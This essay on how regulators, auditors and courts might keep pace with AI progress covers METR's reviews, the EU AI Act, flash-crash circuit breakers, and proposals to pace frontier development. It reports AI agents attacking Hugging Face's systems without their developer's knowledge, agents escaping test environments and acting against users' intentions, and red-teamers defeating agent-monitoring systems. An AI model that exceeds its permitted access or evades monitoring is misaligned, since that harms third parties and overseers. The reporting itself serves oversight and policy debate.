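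In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected that METR has close social ties to the companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

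By the usual test of who pays and who can refuse entry, METR does well on payment but badly on entry. It takes no fee from Anthropic, which gave it only free use of its models for the work, and in August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has also published at least one unwelcome judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Unlike a factory inspector, METR could not act on this finding beyond publishing it.

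That review covered Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July and came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. On Jaffe and Sherburn's trend, the leading models become more than twice as efficient at AI experiments in that time. Four days after the review, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. METR had reviewed the same part of the February risk report on 8 May, so the wait between report and review had not noticeably shortened.

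Narrower inspections are faster. In March a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI in work published in October. Both exercises found new weaknesses. The inspectors could try an attack and see whether it worked, without first agreeing on how dangerous the models were overall.

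Companies also use models internally before releasing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished version shortly before release is too late for harms that arise during development. This weakens the comparison with a steamboat inspector, who could examine a boiler at the dock before it carried passengers. An AI inspector would have to be present while the developer builds the model and uses it internally.

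Waiting for permission to publish can add further delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix any problems before assessors described them in public. That is reasonable for a security flaw, and CERT also worked with software makers on fixes before it published its advisories. The delay is harder to justify for a finding about the company's judgement, which outsiders may need before the company trains its next model.

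Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to a White House deadline of 31 December 2026 for forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made the underlying voluntary commitments only on 29 September. This timetable is very fast by historical standards, partly because nobody had to pass a law. But the auditors may start before they have a common standard to audit against, and the companies will be hiring their own auditors. Congress ended a similar arrangement for steamboats in 1852 by putting the inspectors on salaries.

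### An accident inquiry on the company's terms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July and asked METR and Redwood Research to study what its models had done. Their report and OpenAI's own came out on 26 August, 36 days later, which is about the pace of the Victorian railway inspectors.

However, OpenAI limited the outsiders' study to events between 7 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The researchers had six days on site, and OpenAI could redact their report. By contrast, a Victorian railway company could not choose its inspector or edit his report.

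Within these limits, OpenAI gave the outsiders substantial access. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. METR called this "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. But activity leading up to the attack began in May, as OpenAI staff had already revealed, and the public had to rely on OpenAI's account for everything before 7 July. That account also left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

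METR had proposed a broader kind of inquiry in July, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would establish what the models did and then look for the cause in their training. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, the developer would retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggested that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner through a narrower one.

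Such an inquiry has a large advantage over a railway inquiry because investigators can put a model back into a similar situation many times and change one condition at a time, as the Franklin Institute did with its test boilers. This works only if the company keeps the model and the records and lets outsiders use them.

Accidents can also take time to discover. A railway collision was obvious at once, whereas OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. In September, OpenAI disclosed six new incidents and introduced a process for reporting safety problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). More reports could mean that the models are behaving worse or that staff are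 looking harder. CERT's growing count of internet attacks was ambiguous in the same way.

### Standards and courts

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers took four years to produce its first boiler code after forming a committee. The European Union's experience with AI suggests that writing standards has not become any faster. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the main rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The Act sets broad duties, such as managing risks, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

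The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, to delay the Act's high-risk rules until standards and other support were ready. Under the proposal, the rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 for AI built into products that existing safety laws cover. December 2027 is more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

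Lawmakers can shorten some of this. Emborg explained in Verfassungsblog that the European Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to change the areas on the list of high-risk uses through delegated acts, which avoid the ordinary legislative procedure. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can each block such an act, but they don't have to negotiate every change. Amending the list faster does not, however, help engineers agree on how a company should test the systems on it.

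For general-purpose models, the Commission used a quicker process. Independent experts began drafting a code of practice in September 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to companies either way. The drafters needed less than a year partly because the code describes what companies should do without specifying the details of every test. This allows methods to change, but it also leaves more room for dispute when a regulator has to decide whether a company has complied.

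Courts have the most trouble when a case depends on what technology can do now. In 2004, the Supreme Court used a five-year-old finding on web filters. A finding that old would be useless in a case about what AI can do. Other cases depend on what people did, and evidence of that does not go out of date in the same way.

A current American lawsuit is mostly of the second kind. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The court can establish what the companies said to each other that year no matter what their models can do by the time it rules. It can use procedures that lawyers already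 know, and the defendants have a strong incentive to challenge weak evidence.

A court can take several years to reach a final ruling, which is too late for companies that need to know now whether they may discuss safety with competitors. Cross-examination and appeals take time because they let each side correct the other's mistakes, so a court could not hurry them much without making its findings less reliable.

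### A common text for the public

The Smyth Report gave Americans a common account of the bomb within a week of Hiroshima, because its author had written it in secret beforehand. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group of more than 100 experts who worked on it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report reviews evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It does not recommend policies, so people who disagree about regulation can still use it.

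Its sources are mostly public, which makes it easier to check than the Smyth Report was. But it cannot use much of what companies keep confidential, including the evidence that Anthropic later redacted from METR's assessment.

Reading and reconciling the research takes most of the time, and a yearly edition is soon out of date. The second edition appeared a month before the launch of the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, so it could not cover the models' rapid progress on it. In October 2025, the writers had already begun publishing shorter updates between editions because they thought the field was moving too fast for an annual report. AI tools could help them find and summarise papers, but the experts would still have to agree on the wording, because that agreement makes the text useful to people who do not trust one another.

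An explanation in the report of how developers train models, or of why a high test score can mislead, may stay accurate for years, while a list of what the best models can do may be wrong within months. A legislator can still learn from an old edition how to question a company's claims, but needs newer evidence to judge what the company's models can do.

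## Can institutions act sooner, or can AI development be slowed?

An agency that relies on last year's account of AI is already behind. It can catch up by deciding in advance how it will respond, or by doing its ordinary work faster. Otherwise, AI companies would have to slow down, which several of their leaders now say they want.

Financial markets offer the best evidence on deciding in advance, because by 2010 computers were already trading much faster than any regulator could follow.

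### A five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were falling amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2.32 a fund manager's computer program began selling E-Minis, contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts for nine minutes, then started selling them. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

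At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had set it to do this whenever a chain of automatic orders was about to push the price outside a fixed range. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* recounts.

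Regulators needed far longer to explain what had happened. They published preliminary findings after twelve days (Gensler and Schapiro 2010, *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro*). By then they had collected data on more than 19 billion traded shares, but Euromoney's *FX comment* called their six working hypotheses "not very illuminating". The full findings came out on 30 September, 147 days after the crash (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). Even those were incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

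CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery because it says the pause gave traders time to enter and change their orders. The timing fits, but the company was praising its own system, and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause. The pause also covered only futures. Buyers for many individual shares disappeared at about the same time, and some shares sold for a penny. According to Compliance Week, regulators suspected that differing rules had made this worse, because some exchanges slowed trading in a share while others carried on.

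The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American share markets, acted before the flash crash of May 2010 had been fully explained. In June 2010 it approved a five-minute halt on all American exchanges for any covered share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). In May 2012 it approved price limits, which began to replace these halts in April 2013. Under the limits, shares in most large companies could normally trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over the previous five minutes. If trading stayed at the limit for fifteen seconds, it stopped for five minutes.

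Regulators could introduce a brake on trading much sooner than they could build the records needed to explain why it had been necessary. In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single audit trail that would follow every order from start to finish. It approved their plan in November 2016, and stockbrokers began reporting to the system in June 2020, ten years after the crash.

### What a preset trigger needs

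The pause depended on a price, which the exchange measured continuously and nobody could dispute. The exchange already had authority to stop trading, so no official had to persuade anyone at 2.45. If the software had made a mistake, a five-second pause would have done little harm.

Even a precise trigger can do harm. On 24 August 2015, the new American price limits halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what some of the funds were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused its share markets after a 5 per cent fall and closed them for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Traders who feared being unable to sell had a reason to do so before the limit was reached, and the markets closed early on two of the first four days. The regulator then suspended the rule.

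For AI, lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year fell below this number, including some that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. That would cover more models, but better algorithms could make it obsolete too.

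Companies have also set triggers based on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. A tester might ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the work, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how well the two groups do.

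That gives a number, but experts can dispute it much more easily than a share price. The company also usually decides for itself whether its model has reached the threshold, even if an outside evaluator such as METR has doubts.

An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that every developer pause related work when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought AI laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Almost everyone can agree to that because "sufficiently" leaves open the hard question of how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause.

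OpenAI has voluntarily stopped work twice in 2026, in July and September, after its agents escaped from test environments. An exchange can end a trading halt after a set time, but a company that stops training because it does not understand a model's behaviour needs some evidence that it is safe to continue.

### Can officials use AI to keep up?

As with the audit trail, agencies can speed up administration by collecting records before anyone needs them. They have also begun to use AI to read what they collect. In May 2025 the British government reported that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes. Officials did the same work by hand, and the government said the results were nearly identical. It estimated that wider use could save officials about 75,000 days of work a year.

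The evidence from other institutions is weaker. The US Food and Drug Administration began rolling out an AI assistant, Elsa, widely in June 2025, after a scientist there said it had cut some review tasks from three days to minutes, which was one person's experience rather than a measured average. In July some employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies.

Federal judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew faulty rulings in the same month. In October they told the Senate that members of their staff had used AI to draft the rulings, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The courts had to redo the work.

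Sorting documents is also only part of what makes institutions slow. Suppose an agency takes two years to make a rule and spends three months of that reading public comments. If a tool read them all in a day, the rule would still take about twenty-one months, because the agency also has to hear objections, negotiate and defend the rule in court. AI can also give regulators more to read, as it has for referees in mathematics, because companies can use it to write longer submissions.

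Another problem is that an agency that oversees AI may use tools from the companies it regulates. Consult is part of Humphrey, a set of programs for British officials that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nothing suggests that this distorted the Scottish results. But if a regulator used a company's model to review that company's safety evidence, the same fault could affect both the evidence and the review. A rival's model would help only if it did not share the fault.

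People in the Scottish trial did the same job independently, which was a good safeguard. An agency would need to keep doing this on a sample of its work and retain staff who are able to do it. Otherwise, like Robert Kehoe in his research on lead, it would have no independent results to compare with its own.

### Why no company wants to slow alone

The third possibility is to give institutions more time. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government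 to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this distinction was one reason so many senior people signed the letter.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why AI companies are reluctant to slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does best by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they cooperated. An AI company that slows by itself falls behind its rivals, and the technology may advance almost as fast without it. Critics replied that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Others suspected the companies of trying to shape regulation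 in their own favour, or thought the signers naive about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

OpenAI's two pauses partly support the critics, since they show that a company can pause without a law requiring it. But the company says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and a short stop after an accident is easier to justify to investors than a permanently slower pace.

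Anthropic's chief executive went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that competition for customers and investors was making AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so the company would benefit from a slowdown that kept its competitors behind it.

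### OpenAI's yardstick

Companies that agreed to slow down would need a way to check whether each was keeping its promise. Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that they compare how well their models predict text, and published OpenAI's figures.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. The figures in this dispute describe a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge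 body of text.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to common limits that they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. His example of such a milestone, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

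Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

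Perplexity has advantages over benchmarks. It can track improvements in a model's predictions long after the model has mastered a benchmark. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A company can also measure perplexity before anyone has thought of a test for the new model's particular skills.

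Comparing models from different companies is harder. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, so that the sum of −ln *p* is 100 for both. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, although they predicted the text equally well. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem closer to it than they are. OpenAI employees answered that adjusting for this was not hard. The arithmetic is indeed simple, since one can divide by the number of characters instead. But the companies would also have to test their models on the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

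### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss "an excellent research tool" but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss after pretraining doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

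OpenAI's figures support Kaplan here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pretraining has improved sharply since then, so the measure may be more informative now, though OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

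Kaplan also thinks companies could game the limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model remained just as useful. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection in the comments on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim thought most other measures would be easier to game, but agreed that a company could easily sabotage its score if it set out to.

Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make models more dangerous even if every company obeyed it.

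Both companies accept loss as a fact about a model, so researchers already use it as a reference point. The companies disagree about whether a rule can also be based on it. Congress could limit steamboat boilers to 110 pounds per square inch because high pressure made them burst, but nobody has shown that a given loss makes a model dangerous. The other half of Pachocki's rule, which concerns how well people can monitor models, is even less developed. He can state how close OpenAI's models are to a loss of 0.70, but he has no comparable number for monitoring.

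### What else could a limit measure?

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest three tests for a definition meant to support a limit. Restricting the activity it covers should substantially slow AI progress, the restriction should still work when companies relabel or rearrange their work to escape it, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a particular case.

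In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, and they describe how auditors could check this. A company would log who ran each job on its chips, why and for how long, and then publish the totals. In their illustration, research on capabilities takes 66 per cent of a company's computing without a limit. With a limit, it takes 20 per cent and customers use 51 per cent. They concede that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but estimate that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

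Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how the company allocates its computing power, the share of AI research that AI performs, and how well people oversee the company's agents. Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

On 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and says it is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

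| What the limit would measure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train one model | Regulators can set it before training starts | Better algorithms need less of it |
| Pretraining loss | Keeps changing after models have mastered a benchmark | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Tests of the finished model | Closest to what the model can do | Tests go out of date, and models may recognise them |
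| Share of computing spent on capabilities | Covers every stage of training | Auditors must judge the purpose of each job |
| Days before a model may help build the next | Anyone can count them | Companies can keep using the previous model |

A waiting period is the easiest of these to check once auditors can see which models a company's researchers are using. It is less clear how much it would slow progress, because researchers would keep working with the older model, but it would give outsiders some time to examine the new one. METR needed sixteen weeks to review Anthropic's risk report on its July models, so even a 90-day wait would have ended before the review did. METR's three-week attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitoring would fit within a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one.

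### Who could make companies obey?

Companies that agree with one another to slow down may break competition law. In their September 2026 lawsuit, chatbot subscribers allege that four companies already have. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as limits each laboratory would adopt individually, which sounds legally safer than a joint agreement. But a court might consider what the companies had said to one another as well as the form of their promises.

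A law would remove most of this difficulty, because companies can obey it without agreeing with one another. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for such a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and support for pacing the frontier.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). That would be very fast for a treaty. The treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons came more than twenty years after the Baruch Plan.

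Many plans for an international agreement rely on inspectors monitoring large groups of chips, on the theory that nobody can build a dangerous model without them. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that McCandlish's disclosure undermines this, because a model that needs less computing is easier to train unobserved. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may still have exceeded 10^26 operations. Even so, the amount of computing that inspectors would have to detect is falling.

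### The case against slowing

Slowing AI would delay its benefits as well as its harms. Amodei makes this point himself, writing that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he hopes, any delay will mean the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived. How much is lost depends on which work slows down. Dean and Larsen's scheme would let companies keep serving customers with existing models, so hospitals and laboratories could still use them.

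Delay is expensive for the companies too. Willison (2026) argued in June that they recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay shortens that period. But if every company waited equally long, competitors would also take longer to catch up, so the argument is strongest against rules that bind only some companies.

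Stein-Perlman supports pacing but thinks limits on finished models are a poor way to do it. Researchers would keep discovering better methods and could quickly make up the lost progress once the limit ended. A rival that stole those methods might also force the slowdown to end early. He doubts that anyone could soon produce strong evidence that it was safe to resume. Without that evidence, a limit would either last indefinitely or end for commercial or political reasons.

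AI development would also have to slow a great deal for existing procedures to keep up. If Jaffe and Sherburn's three-month doubling in efficiency at AI experiments continued, efficiency would double eight times during a two-year rulemaking, a 256-fold gain. If governments somehow halved that pace, it would still double four times, a 16-fold gain. Regulators would still need to draft a rule that allowed for very different models by the time they finished.
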